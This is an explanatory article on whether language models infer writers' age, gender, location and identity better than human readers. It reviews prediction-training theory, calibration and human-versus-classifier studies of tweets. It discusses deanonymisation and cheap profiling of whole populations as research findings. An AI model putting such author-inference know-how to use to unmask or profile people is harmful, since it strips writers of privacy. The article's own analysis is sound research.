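# Whether language models infer authors' hidden traits and identity better than human readers

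## What it means for a model to infer a writer's traits better than a person

A text often reveals facts about its writer that it does not state, and language models can infer many of them. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a Reddit-style comment whose writer complains about a nasty intersection on the way to work and about always getting stuck there "waiting for a hook turn". The comment names no city, but OpenAI's GPT-4 inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne, because drivers make hook turns, a type of traffic manoeuvre, mainly there. The researchers invented the comment to protect real users, but kept its content close to that of the Reddit profiles they used to compare GPT-4 with human labellers.

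A stronger claim based on such feats is that a program trained to predict text ends up with a better model of the writers than people have. What comes next in a text depends partly on who is writing it, so training on prediction should reward knowledge about writers. *Language Models Model Us* (2024), a post that reports tests of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on dating profiles, describes the goal of such training as understanding unknown authors well enough to predict their words. In the comments, one reader called this ability "truesight", and another wondered what follows if models are superhuman at it. The post's author replied that nobody had yet shown that they were, but that it would be surprising if they did not become so within another generation or two of models.

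### Training on prediction, and what comes after it

A language model assigns probabilities to the next token, which is a word or part of a word, given the text before it. After "stuck there waiting for a hook", a good model gives "turn" a high probability. Developers train the model on an enormous amount of text, much of it from web pages, along with textbooks, academic papers and computer code. They repeatedly adjust the model's internal numbers so that it gives more probability to the token that actually comes next. The log loss at each token is the negative logarithm of that probability. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits, so it is 1 bit if the model gave "turn" a probability of one half and 3 bits if it gave it one eighth. The loss doesn't directly measure what the model knows about writers, so at this stage the model learns about them either because that knowledge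 lowers the loss or as a by-product of learning something else that does.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the product of this stage a base model. A base model continues text, and *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes how it treats even an instruction as more text to continue. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) point out in *Position* that this causes a problem for testing. Good textbooks include wrong answers to show students common mistakes, so a likely continuation of a question may be a wrong answer followed by an explanation of the error. By the same reasoning, a base model's wrong answer about a writer's age may not be the best estimate it could have given.

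Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on chosen examples, typically instructions paired with good responses. In reinforcement learning, they reward or penalise outputs based on human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, on whether the answer is correct.

Most of the systems that researchers have tested on inferring writers' traits and names have had post-training, so few were trained only on prediction. The post-trained systems include GPT-4 in the Reddit study, GPT-3.5 on the dating profiles, and every system asked to name the writers of reviews, stories and comments in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026). The term "base model" has also become loose, because many developers now add a phase between pretraining and post-training.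 *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the data for this phase often include material already formatted as instructions.

Prediction describes how a model is trained and reveals little about what happens inside the trained model. In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, the essayist Scott Alexander compares this training to evolution, which shaped humans to survive and reproduce, even though people don't think about reproduction when they do arithmetic. On this view, a model could well hold something like a picture of the writer, but experiments are needed to show whether it does.

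### Two tasks and how researchers score them

Placing the commuter in Melbourne is attribute inference, which means guessing a fact about the writer that the text does not state, such as age, sex, location or personality. Author identification means naming the person or account that wrote the text. General knowledge about traffic is enough to place a stranger in Melbourne, but a model can name a writer only if it has some record of that writer's name and work, usually from its training data. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy at naming writers depended on how much of their work was probably in a model's training data. A model that easily names famous writers may therefore be no better than a person at judging an unknown one.

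In a closed-set test the answer comes from a given list, and in an open-ended test there is no list. The difference can be very large on the same text. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, took three handwritten answers to an exam question about happiness, from writers aged 17, 28 and 45, and asked six models to match each answer to a writer's age and sex. Claude Fable 5, from the company Anthropic, matched the seventeen-year-old's rather formal answer correctly in 33 of 36 trials. Lee then withheld the list and accepted any estimate within three years of the truth, or any range that contained it. On those terms the same model was right about the same answer 26% of the time. Ruling out a 28-year-old and a 45-year-old is a good deal easier than estimating an age. Lee chose texts whose style runs against their writers' ages, and there are only three of them, so the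 figures show what the format can do and give no general error rate. (Research on authorship also has the term "open-set", with a different meaning: there is a list, but *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (2025) explains that the true author may be missing from it.)

The usual score is top-1 accuracy, the share of cases in which the first guess is right. If a model answers "Melbourne, Sydney, Perth" for a writer who lives in Sydney, the answer is wrong under top-1 accuracy but would be right under a score that counted the first three guesses.

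An accuracy score means little without the chance level, which is the score that guessing alone would get. In Lee's matching task, which pairs three answers with three writers, chance is one third, or an average of one correct answer per session. Three of the six models averaged between 0.69 and 1.05. When one answer is much more common than the others, always giving that answer can score far above an even split. For the dating profiles in *Language Models Model Us*, this approach would have been right about 93% of the writers' sexual orientations, so GPT-3.5's accuracy of 67% was worse than it could have got without reading the text. On gender, the same approach would have scored 50% and GPT-3.5 scored 86%, which is evidence that it inferred gender from the text.

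A calibrated model is right on about 80% of the answers to which it gives 80% confidence. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, argue that prediction training produces calibration as a by-product. If a model puts 70% of its probability on answers that are right only 60% of the time, moving some of that probability elsewhere would lower its loss, and training tends to find such easy improvements. Their base models were well calibrated when they answered questions briefly, but lost that calibration after post-training with reinforcement learning. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reprints results showing the same pattern for GPT-4 before and after reinforcement learning. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), calibration suffers even where accuracy improves, partly because most benchmarks give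 "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, which makes a blind guess the better policy.

Post-trained models can be overconfident or underconfident when they make guesses about writers. In Lee's basic matching test, DeepSeek V4 reported 88% confidence on average and was right 23% of the time. When Claude Fable 5.2 named the writers of recent public texts for Desai and colleagues, it reported 17% confidence on average and was right 27% of the time. But when it reported 25% or more, it was right in 87% of cases. Such confidence is useful even though it doesn't match the model's accuracy, because it separates good guesses from bad ones.

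### Four conditions for the full claim

A finding supports the full claim only if the human and the model see the same information, the correct answer comes from a source other than a reader's guess, the humans are competent and motivated, and the model's ability comes from prediction training.

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a proposal from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) ask that people and AI systems be given the same instructions, response format and access to tools. The people who labelled Reddit comments for Staab and colleagues had more information than GPT-4, because they could see which forum a comment came from and, in the hardest cases, could search the web. A win with less information is stronger evidence of a model's ability than a win on equal terms, but a loss is hard to interpret. The model can also have the advantage, since it has learned from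 a large part of the web. A reader who isn't allowed to look up "hook turn" could fail for lack of a fact that a quick search would provide.

How a study obtains its correct answers limits what it can find. Staab and colleagues scored GPT-4 against labels they had produced by reading the profiles, so any disagreement with a label counted as the model's error. If a reader is right about 80% of writers, a model that is right about all of them will score 80% against that reader's labels, while the reader will score 100%. No model can outscore the person who wrote the labels on such a test. *Language Models Model Us* used answers that writers had entered in their own profiles, and Lee used ages recorded when the writers handed in their texts. People sometimes misstate their age on a dating site, but such errors do not automatically favour the human reader.

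Whether a model beats human readers can depend entirely on which readers a study recruits. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, reviews research on whether people can tell AI-written text from human writing. Ordinary readers perform close to chance, and only people who often use language models for their own writing appear to do it reliably. A moderately good program would therefore beat the ordinary readers but might not beat the frequent users. *TasteVal* (2026), which measures how well AI systems design experiments, sets a demanding human baseline. It recruited 24 people with research experience in the subject of their task and paid each of them to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. At least two of them attempted each task, within the same limits of time and computing as the AI, and the best human attempt became the standard. A comparable baseline for guessing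 a stranger's age or home town might use teachers, dialect specialists or people who have lived in the places concerned, and give them some reason to try hard. Lee's study has no human baseline, so we cannot tell from it whether the weaker models read badly or whether almost anyone would misjudge those three answers.

To trace an ability to prediction training, researchers need to test the base model, preferably alongside its post-trained version on the same texts. Laubrock did this for six base models, asking whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal states separated the two kinds of text well. The models' own answers did not, and often ranked the texts in reverse order. Post-training made the answers worse, lowering d′ by an average of 0.34, where a d′ of 0 means no ability to tell the two kinds apart. Post-training had the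 opposite effect when the task was to judge whether statements with and without "not" were true. Several base models failed to use the information in their internal states, and post-training corrected their answers. Whether a person wrote a text is a cruder question than how old the writer was, so these results apply to trait inference only by analogy. They suggest that when a post-trained model fails to guess a trait, its base model may still have held the information, and that post-training may be partly responsible when it succeeds.

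### Faster, broader or more accurate

Staab and colleagues reported that models inferred traits at about a hundredth of the cost of human labellers and in 1/240 of the time. That may be the paper's most important result for privacy, since it makes profiling whole populations affordable. But it doesn't show that models infer traits more accurately than people, and the researchers described the models' accuracy as near that of human experts. Burnell and colleagues likewise treat response speed and correctness as separate measures.

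A model can outscore every individual reader because it knows about more places, even if local readers are more accurate about their own. Anyone who drives in central Melbourne will recognise a hook turn, but GPT-4 also knows the road rules, drinks and slang of many other places. If a hundred comments came from a hundred cities, each with one local clue, and one reader came from each city, a model that placed ninety of the comments would easily beat every reader, because each reader knows only a few cities. Yet for every comment, including the ten the model missed, one of the readers would have got it right. In the Reddit study, GPT-4 did better on cases where the labellers had needed a web search than on cases that had called for harder reasoning, which hints that its advantage comes from breadth of knowledge.

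Language models learn to predict text from all kinds of places and occupations, so their training should reward broad knowledge of writers. A study that found only this breadth would still be evidence that the training teaches a model about people, but it would support a weaker claim than the full one, which requires the model to be more accurate than the best person on a given text.

Researchers have to choose the best human reader before scoring the guesses, or base the choice on each reader's record over many texts. If twenty people guessed a writer's sex by tossing coins, several would almost certainly be right, and a researcher who then picked them as the experts would set a standard that no model could beat. Burnell and colleagues prefer to report the percentage of the human sample that a system outperforms. They consider matching the top scorer a somewhat stronger test, but note that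 the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify.

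## Why predicting text can reward guessing who wrote it

A writer who spells "colour" with a u will probably spell "harbour" with one too, so noticing the first spelling helps predict the second. A language model in training can lower its log loss in the same way. Probability theory gives the exact size of this reward, which is large at a few points in a text and close to zero at most others.

### The mixture formula

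Suppose that texts come from several kinds of author. The probability of the next token is then a weighted average over the kinds:

P(next token | text so far) = Σ P(kind | text so far) × P(next token | kind, text so far)

The vertical bar means "given", and Σ means the sum over all kinds of author. Each term multiplies the probability of one kind of author, given the text so far, by the probability that such an author would write the token next. Bayes' rule updates the first probability with each new token, raising it for the kinds of author who often use that token in such a place and lowering it for the others.

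In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) apply the formula to concepts, their term for hidden properties that govern a whole document. One concept is the format of a short biography, which usually gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. A model that predicted such documents perfectly would give the same probabilities as someone who inferred the concept from the text so far. Xie and colleagues call this inference implicit because developers don't train the model to make it as a separate task.

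Suppose a text is equally likely to come from either of two kinds of writer. The first kind writes "colour" rather than "color" 95% of the time, and the second does so 3% of the time. With no other clue, the probability of "colour" is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.03 = 0.49. But suppose the word "lorry" has already appeared, and the first kind of writer is 100 times more likely to use it. The odds that the writer is the first kind rise from 1:1 to 100:1, a probability of about 99%. If "lorry" has no other bearing on the spelling, the probability of "colour" rises to about 94%.

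In texts that contain "lorry", a model that ignored the word and stayed at 49% would have an expected loss on the spelling of 0.94 × log₂(1/0.49) + 0.06 × log₂(1/0.51), or about 1.03 bits. A model that used the word would have an expected loss of about 0.32 bits. Training therefore rewards using the word, because doing so lowers the expected loss by about 0.7 bits each time.

### Being told the author and working it out

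Knowing the author changes the loss on a token from −log₂ P(token | text so far) to −log₂ P(token | author, text so far). The saving, which is the first loss minus the second, can be negative on a single token, since writers of the first kind do sometimes write "color". Averaged over all authors and tokens, the saving is by definition the conditional mutual information between the author and the next token, given the text so far, which is never below zero. Jiao, Courtade and colleagues (2014) proved in *Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information* that, when there are at least three possible outcomes, mutual information is the only measure of the benefit of such extra information, up to a constant factor, that meets a basic consistency condition.

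In the spelling example, labelling the kind of writer at the start of the text lowers the expected loss by 0.76 bits, from 1.00 to 0.24. After "lorry", the label lowers it by only 0.04 bits, because the text has already revealed the kind of writer. Models don't get such labels in training, so training rewards inferring who is writing from the words, and a model that does this well would gain little from a label.

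Several results on real text fit this pattern. *The Author-Topic Model for Authors and Documents* (2012) tested statistical models on conference papers, and the one that used the author's identity had an advantage when it had seen little of the paper. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) notes that putting information about a document's source in front of it does not lower the training loss. In *Human Language Modeling* (2022), a model that read a user's earlier messages had a perplexity more than 46% below that of a model trained on single messages. Perplexity is 2 to the power of the average loss in bits, so this is a reduction of about 0.9 bits per token. Only part of this large reduction can come from knowledge of the person, because earlier messages also reveal what the user is currently talking about. The benefit of adding more history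 also diminished.

Guessing the author saves no bits where both kinds of author write alike. Almost everybody writes "much" after "thank you very", whatever their age. If "colour" or "color" comes up once in 5,000 tokens, a saving of 0.76 bits there averages about 0.00015 bits per token. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) found that the strong statistical dependence between characters fades within about 5 to 10 characters, so most of what predicts a token is in the text just before it. *Truesight*, a blog post that proposes a benchmark for author inference, therefore overstates the general case when it claims that the strongest predictor of the next token is who is writing.

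They also found that the loss keeps falling slowly as the context grows to about 10,000 characters of web text. One explanation they consider is a hidden variable common to the whole text, which the model estimates more precisely as it gets more text. The author could be such a variable, but so could the topic or genre, and the loss curve can't distinguish between them.

Real writers are also less consistent than the two invented kinds. In *Spelling convention sensitivity in neural language models*, Nielsen, Kirov and Roark (2023) counted pairs of words with distinct British and American spellings in a large collection of web pages. When the words were not adjacent, the second had a British spelling 73% of the time if the first was British and 7% of the time if the first was American. About a fifth of the spellings were British, so knowing one earlier spelling reduces uncertainty about the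 next by roughly a quarter of a bit on average.

### Yudkowsky's argument and Kulveit's reply

Yudkowsky (2023) argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that, contrary to a common assumption, a model trained on human text can become more capable than the humans who wrote it, because predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. Suppose a web page lists hashes, which are scrambled codes computed from phrases, each followed by its original phrase. Making the list is easy, but predicting a phrase from its hash would require reversing a calculation that cryptographers designed to be irreversible. Predicting a paper's results section likewise requires foreseeing the outcome of an experiment that the scientist had already run before writing.

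The argument applies to people as well as facts. Making a slip takes no effort, but predicting which slip someone will make requires knowing that person very well. Yudkowsky imagines someone making up nonsense words, and a mind that has perhaps read everything the speaker has posted and gives the correct next word a 20% chance. He thinks that identifying the speaker that precisely takes more mental work than talking does. Such a mind could also play the speaker as an actress plays a part, without sharing the speaker's limits. He calls it a "naked mathematical truth" that the training task is harder than being an actual human, and concludes that it would be surprising if models ended up thinking as humans do.

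Jan Kulveit answered in the comments the next day. He agreed that the task of predicting the internet doesn't stop at human level, but denied that the rest of the argument follows. He argued that part of what human brains do is predict what the senses will report, which is just as open-ended a task. People and models differ in the data they predict, how they are built and how much computing they can use, but both have to put limited resources where they reduce error most. We therefore can't tell much about what a system will learn from what its loss function would reward, just as people would profit from predicting lottery numbers but can't do it. A predictor with limited resources might well learn a writer's systematic errors, perhaps by reproducing the process behind them, but would waste effort trying to learn the random ones.

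Yudkowsky replied that he had meant only that being human isn't enough to do the model's task. Kulveit accepted this but still held that parts of the reasoning were invalid. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made a similar point with a game of rock paper scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, so in one sense the game is harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. But if a trained program wins a third of its games, the difficulty of perfect play reveals nothing interesting about that program. A later reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* complained that the post argues for a modest claim about the training task but ends with a bolder one about what the trained systems are.

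Yudkowsky is right that human authorship of the text sets no upper limit on a model's abilities, and Kulveit is right that this leaves open what a real model learns. For inferring traits, though, the relevant comparison is with a human reader, rather than the author. A 45-year-old from Melbourne can write like one without inferring her own age or city, but predicting her text does call for that inference. A human reader who tries to guess her age faces the same task as the model, and Yudkowsky's argument doesn't show which of them will do it better.

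The evidence in the text also limits author inference. In the spelling example, "lorry" justifies odds of at most 100 to 1, however capable the reader is. If a comment holds no clue to the writer's sex, even a perfect predictor can only use how common each sex is among such writers. Where good human readers already come close to this limit, a model can do only slightly better.

Kulveit also called GPT-4 "width superhuman", the same breadth advantage that a model has over readers who each know only a few cities. He guessed that if every human studied one other person's writing, humanity as a whole would predict text significantly better than GPT-4. His conjecture was about a 2023 model, but it suggests that models should have the least clear advantage over people who know the writer.

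Christiano asked whether a model reasons in order to predict what people will write, or reasons by predicting what people would write. In the second case, a model can learn useful reasoning steps because people wrote them down. For example, forum users sometimes guess where a stranger comes from and explain their guess, and a model that learns to continue such explanations learns to make them. Much of that skill would come from human readers, even if the model applied it to more places than any of them could.

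### From reward to superhuman ability

Concluding from the mixture formula that a model infers authors' traits and identity better than people do requires separate evidence for four claims. The training objective has to permit author inference, the objective has to reward it, training has to produce it, and the resulting ability has to exceed that of human readers. *Truesight* infers the skill directly from the reward, on the ground that the model "needs to learn this anyway".

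Log loss permits the inference, since improvements in the estimate of the author still count after it reaches human level. The formula shows that log loss also rewards the inference wherever authors differ in ways the text hasn't yet revealed. It takes experiments to find out whether the differences that help prediction are the ones people care about, such as personality. In *Personality Latents*, Cho and Cheong (2026) left a language model unchanged and assigned each person a list of 128 numbers to steer it. They adjusted the numbers until the model predicted that person's posts better than before, and better than it did with someone else's numbers. This training used no personality labels. They then had the steered model answer everyday questions and used classifiers trained on human posts to infer personality from the answers.

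They scored the result by AUC, the chance that a person with a trait gets a higher score than a person without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For the four scales of Myers-Briggs, a popular personality typology, the AUC was 0.75 with the person's own numbers and 0.50 with another person's. For essays by people who had filled in a personality questionnaire, it was only 0.56 with their own numbers and 0.47 with another person's. The Myers-Briggs labels were types that users displayed on a forum, and people who display their type may also write about it. So prediction rewards information that overlaps with personality, but the essay results suggest the overlap can be slight.

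The best evidence that models learn such information in training comes from small, controlled experiments. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) invented an encyclopedia with three types of author. One type believes a set A of statements, another believes a different set B, and the third believes everything in both. He trained a small network to predict 10,000 articles without author labels. From the network's internal state after five tokens, a simple classifier identified the type of author with 98% accuracy. The highest achievable accuracy is about 97.9% if each statement is one token and the two sets are equally large and don't overlap. This is because a third of the authors believe both sets, and 1 time in 16 such an author draws all five statements from the same set, which makes them indistinguishable from an author who believes only that set.

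In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained models from scratch to predict the next character in records of 16 million online chess games played by real people, with no information about the players or the rules. A simple classifier on the larger model's internal activity distinguished weak players (rated below 1550) from strong ones (above 2050) with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for the same network with random weights. Pushing the internal activity towards "high skill" also raised the model's win rate against a weak chess program from 16.7% to 43.2% in games that began with 20 random moves. The model therefore learned about the skill of the people behind the text from prediction alone, although the text was chess moves rather than prose.

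*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* gives a hint of why models learn to infer hidden properties of a text. In its experiments with artificial languages, models trained with labels about each text were worse at inferring these properties from short prompts than models trained without labels, for which the inference was more useful during training. With longer prompts, the difference disappeared.

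However, training doesn't teach a model to use every clue that would improve its predictions. Nielsen and colleagues tested whether GPT-2, a pure next-token predictor from 2019, kept to one spelling convention. When a British spelling came directly before, the model gave the British form of the next word an average probability of 64%, close to the 66% in its training data. With ten neutral words in between, this fell to 51%, although the figure in the training data was 72%. GPT-2 is tiny by present standards, so newer models may have closed this gap. Scheibner and colleagues found that a model's use of nearby text approached its final level early in training, while its use of distant text improved much more slowly. A model should therefore be relatively late in learning to use clues about an author that build up over pages.

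Training loss is an unreliable measure of how well a model infers hidden concepts. In experiments on artificial text, Xie and colleagues found that larger models inferred the concept from examples better than smaller models with the same training loss. They also proved that a model will settle on the correct concept as the number of examples grows, but they assumed that the model fits its training distribution exactly and that each example carries enough evidence to tell the concepts apart.

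None of these experiments compared a model with people, so they can't show that models do better than human readers. A strong chess player, for example, might judge an opponent's rating from thirty moves better than Karvonen's classifier did.

### Tracking style without representing a person

A model can use "lorry" to predict "colour" just by learning that the two words tend to occur together, without representing anything like a British person. Log loss scores only the probabilities a model gives, so a model with a detailed representation of the writer and one with a large table of word associations get the same score if their probabilities agree. The "kinds" in the mixture formula can also be newspapers, forums or spellcheckers. A model that took every spelling as a sign of nationality would misjudge a British author whose American publisher changed the spelling.

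Nielsen and colleagues tested whether T5, a model trained to fill in blanks, had learned British spelling as a general pattern or only which particular words go together. They gave it invented words such as "glavour" and "glavor". After a real British spelling, T5 gave the British-looking invented form only 44% on average, compared with 61% for real words. It had mostly learned associations between particular words, and had learned the general pattern only weakly.

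If a model represents the writer, a clue in one area, such as vocabulary, should also shift its predictions in others, such as opinions or date formats, even where the specific words have rarely occurred together. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses the word "persona" for the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. It treats the idea that pretraining teaches models to simulate the personas in their data as a hypothesis. Andreas likewise claims only that models sometimes infer partial, approximate representations of an author's beliefs and goals. Researchers have decoded authors' traits from the internal activity of language models.

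A newer experiment tracks such a representation as it forms. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) showed a model a growing series of first-person statements typical of one persona, and described its internal state as a weighted mix of three personas. By the end, the weight on the correct persona averaged 0.96. This looks like the updating in the mixture formula, but the model's prior probabilities for the personas are unknown, so the researchers couldn't check the weights against Bayes' rule. The statements were also chosen to express a persona, which makes it much easier to infer than an author's traits are from an ordinary comment about traffic.

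### Measuring author inference in bits

The essayist Gwern's *Quantifying Truesight With SAEs* proposes a way to measure how much inferring the author helps a model predict text. It uses sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many simpler features, most of them zero for any given text. A researcher would run many texts by one author through the model and select the features that stay active whatever the topic, which make up the author's persona. The researcher would then force the model to keep that persona while it predicts a text by a different author, and measure how much the loss rises.

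Gwern gives "~0.01 bits per character on a social media corpus" as a hypothetical result. Gwern then proposes telling the model the author's age, sex or location in words and measuring how much of the lost predictive performance this restores. Gwern expects these facts and the author's name to account for most of the benefit, and tens of thousands of subtler attributes to account for the rest.

Forcing a false persona on a model would overstate what it gains from inferring the true one. In the spelling example, not knowing the kind of writer adds 0.76 bits to the model's loss on the spelling, while being certain of the wrong kind adds about 4.3 bits on average, because the model then gives only 3% or 5% to the spelling that the writer nearly always uses. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) applies a simpler test to computer code, in which a small model trained on one programmer's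 code predicts another's. Its scores could also overstate the value of knowing the author. A fairer comparison would replace the false persona with an average over many authors, though the model might then work out the author again from the text.

Even a very small saving per character could help identify an author. The total saving over a text from being told its author equals the information the text carries about the author. If the saving really averaged 0.01 bits per character, a 1,000-character comment would carry 10 bits, in principle enough to pick out one writer from about a thousand equally likely ones.

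## Age and gender judged against writers' own records

Age and gender are the easiest traits on which to compare programs with people, because many websites ask users to enter both. A researcher can then check guesses about a text against what its writer reported, without relying on other readers' guesses for the right answer. Researchers were comparing programs with people in this way years before large language models existed, using classifiers, which are programs that learn from texts labelled with the right answer.

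### Paid readers against a word-counting classifier

For *Discriminating Gender on Twitter* (2011), Burger, Henderson and colleagues collected about 184,000 Twitter accounts whose users had linked to a blog. The blog sites made users choose their gender from a menu, and the researchers assigned that choice to the Twitter account. As a check, they looked through 1,000 Twitter self-descriptions for phrases such as "mother to 3 boys". The phrase matched the blog gender in all 136 cases that had both.

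Their classifier used more than 13 million features of the tweets, including words, pairs of words and strings of up to five characters. It recorded only whether each feature appeared, and learned how much weight to give it from nearly 147,000 labelled users. "Love", "cute", "haha" and a typed heart pointed to women, while "Google" and web addresses beginning with "http" pointed to men. On 18,380 other users, with an average of about 22 tweets each, the classifier was right 75.5% of the time, compared with 54.9% for always answering "female".

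The researchers then paid 794 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, to read the same users' tweets, with five workers judging each user. The average worker's accuracy was 68.7%, but accuracy across all responses was only 60.4%, apparently because a few inaccurate workers judged a great many users. This apparently also explains why a majority vote of the five workers was right only 65.7% of the time. Of the 130 workers who judged at least 100 users, only about 5% beat the classifier, and some of those may have had users who were easier to judge.

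### Fairer comparisons

For *Why Gender and Age Prediction from Tweets is Hard*, Nguyen, Trieschnigg and colleagues (2014) recruited volunteers through an online game that challenged visitors to beat a computer. Players read 20 to 40 tweets by a Dutch Twitter user, guessed the user's sex and age, and then saw the right answer. The researchers had replaced names in the tweets with similar ones. They collected 41,989 guesses about 200 users, or about 210 per user.

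Players who made at least seven guesses were right about sex 71% of the time on average, and a classifier that used single words was right 69% of the time. The majority vote of all players was right 84% of the time. On age, individual players were off by 5.75 years on average and the program by 6.15 years, while the average of all players' guesses was off by 4.84 years. Annotators determined the correct answers, partly by searching the users' Facebook and LinkedIn pages, so these answers depend more on readers' judgment than a form filled in by the writer would.

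In *Analyzing Biases in Human Perception of User Age and Gender from Text*, Flekova, Carpenter and colleagues (2016) compared readers' guesses with users' self-reported gender and age. They studied gender in 2,607 users from the Burger dataset, and age in 826 people who had given their year of birth in a survey. Nine paid readers judged each user from 20 tweets. In a tenth of the tasks, the tweets stated the answer, and the researchers removed the 28 readers who got two of these tasks wrong. Individual readers were right about gender 75.7% of the time, and the majority vote of the nine was right 85.8% of the time. A classifier trained on 11,196 other users was right 82.9% of the time, but it used 100 tweets per user rather than 20.

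van der Goot, Ljubešić and colleagues (2018), in *Bleaching Text*, measured how much the amount of text matters. Dutch readers guessed the gender of Dutch users from 20 tweets and scored 70.5%. A word-based classifier scored 69.0% on the same 20 tweets but 81.0% with 200 tweets per user.

| Study | One reader | Readers combined | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burger and colleagues | 68.7% | 65.7% (5 readers) | 75.5% |
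| Nguyen and colleagues | 71% | 84% (about 210 guesses) | 69% |
| Flekova and colleagues | 75.7% | 85.8% (9 readers) | 82.9% (with more text) |
| van der Goot and colleagues | 70.5% | not reported | 69.0%, or 81.0% with ten times the text |

A single reader and a simple classifier guessed gender about equally well from the same small amount of text. Classifiers improved when they had more text, and people improved when researchers pooled their guesses. A program can therefore beat a single reader at this task without beating the pooled guesses of nine.

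The 2018 study also asked people to guess gender in languages they did not know. Dutch speakers were right about 58.7% of Portuguese writers, and French speakers about 60.3% of Dutch writers (chance was 50%). Word-based classifiers trained on other languages did no better than chance. The researchers also trained models on "bleached" text, which keeps only abstract features such as word length, punctuation, capital letters and emoji. With 200 tweets per user, these models scored 61.5% and 62.0%, about the same as the readers. With the 20 tweets that the readers had, they scored 57.0% and 50.5%. People can evidently pick up some cues to gender from the look of a text alone, and they needed fewer tweets than the models to do so.

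This result casts some doubt on the size of the classifier's win in 2011. About a third of the users in the Burger dataset wrote in a language other than English, and the researchers don't report matching workers to languages they knew. Suppose a worker correctly judges 70.5% of users who write in a familiar language and 60% of those who write in an unfamiliar one. If a third of the users write in an unfamiliar language, the worker's average drops by 3.5 points, about half the gap between the average worker and the classifier.

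### Stereotypes as cues

Readers who see only a few tweets rely on their beliefs about men and women, or about young and old people. Flekova and colleagues found that these beliefs were mostly right about the direction of the differences. Readers associated sport, politics, business and technology with men, and feelings, shopping, housework and beauty with women, and all of these associations held in this sample. They took political and business topics as signs of an older writer, and slang and the word "I" as signs of a younger one.

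Readers misused some of these cues, though probably fewer than the researchers' list suggests. The researchers conclude that readers rely too heavily on these stereotypes because each topic correlated more strongly with readers' guesses than with the truth. Even a perfect reader's guesses would show this pattern, because guesses depend only on the text, while a person's actual gender does not. But for a perfect reader, the correlation with the guesses would exceed the correlation with the truth by the same proportion for every topic, and for the real readers that proportion varied widely. A group of words about golf had a correlation of 0.28 with guessed age and 0.09 with real age, a ratio of more than three. For a group of politicians' names, the figures were 0.29 and 0.23, a ratio of about 1.3. Readers also took angry tweets as a sign of youth, although anger had almost no correlation with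 age.

Practice did not make readers more accurate. Those who judged many users did no better than those who judged few, although they were not told the right answers as they went. Players of the Dutch game were told the right answer after every guess and did not improve either, though few played more than a handful of rounds.

Readers more often mistook men for women, while the classifier more often mistook women for men. When Flekova and colleagues combined the two, accuracy rose to 87.7%, higher than either alone. They also trained one classifier on the readers' majority guesses, which scored 83.4% on new users, and another on the users' own answers, which scored 85.3%. Like the readers, the classifier trained on guesses mistook men for women more often than the reverse, so a program can learn readers' errors from their labels.

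### Writers who do not fit the pattern

One user in the Dutch game was a 16-year-old boy whose tweets were full of hearts and affectionate messages. Of the 181 players who read them, 77% guessed the writer was female. His account showed that he mostly talked with girls, and Nguyen and colleagues suggest that he had adapted his style to theirs.

Nguyen and colleagues argue that some people's writing limits how accurately anyone can guess their gender or age. Sociolinguists, who study how language varies between social groups, treat gender and age partly as identities that people express to different degrees in different company. One forty-year-old woman in the game wrote about politics and a fall she had had, with few of the markers that players associate with either sex, and only 46% of players guessed that she was female. Most players misjudged the sex of 16% of the users, and the classifier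 made the same mistake for 10.5% of all users. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that between 10.5% and 16% of the users do not write in the way the crowd associates with their sex, and they question whether programs that use only text can do much better.

Suppose nine in ten people who write tweets like the boy's are girls. The best guess for all of them is "girl", which will be wrong for one in ten. A perfect reader would therefore still misjudge the boy, but with 90% confidence rather than 100%. For any text, the best possible accuracy is the probability of the more likely answer given that text. For the whole task, it is the average of those probabilities over all texts.

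The counts from the game support part of this argument. The majority of players got 32 of the 200 users wrong, and the classifier got only 11 of those 32 right, fewer than expected by chance. The cues that misled people therefore also misled a program that had learned from real examples, which suggests that the cues are usually reliable and these writers are exceptions. Flekova and colleagues report a similar pattern, with readers and classifier both wrong about roughly 9% of their users.

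Accuracy could still exceed 84% or even 90% with more text, because both figures come from a few dozen tweets and more text can contain clues that outweigh a misleading style. Nguyen and colleagues say that the crowd need not be the upper bound, and Flekova and colleagues cite gender classifiers with an accuracy above 90%. Still, a model has little room to outdo nine careful readers on gender when all of them have the same short text.

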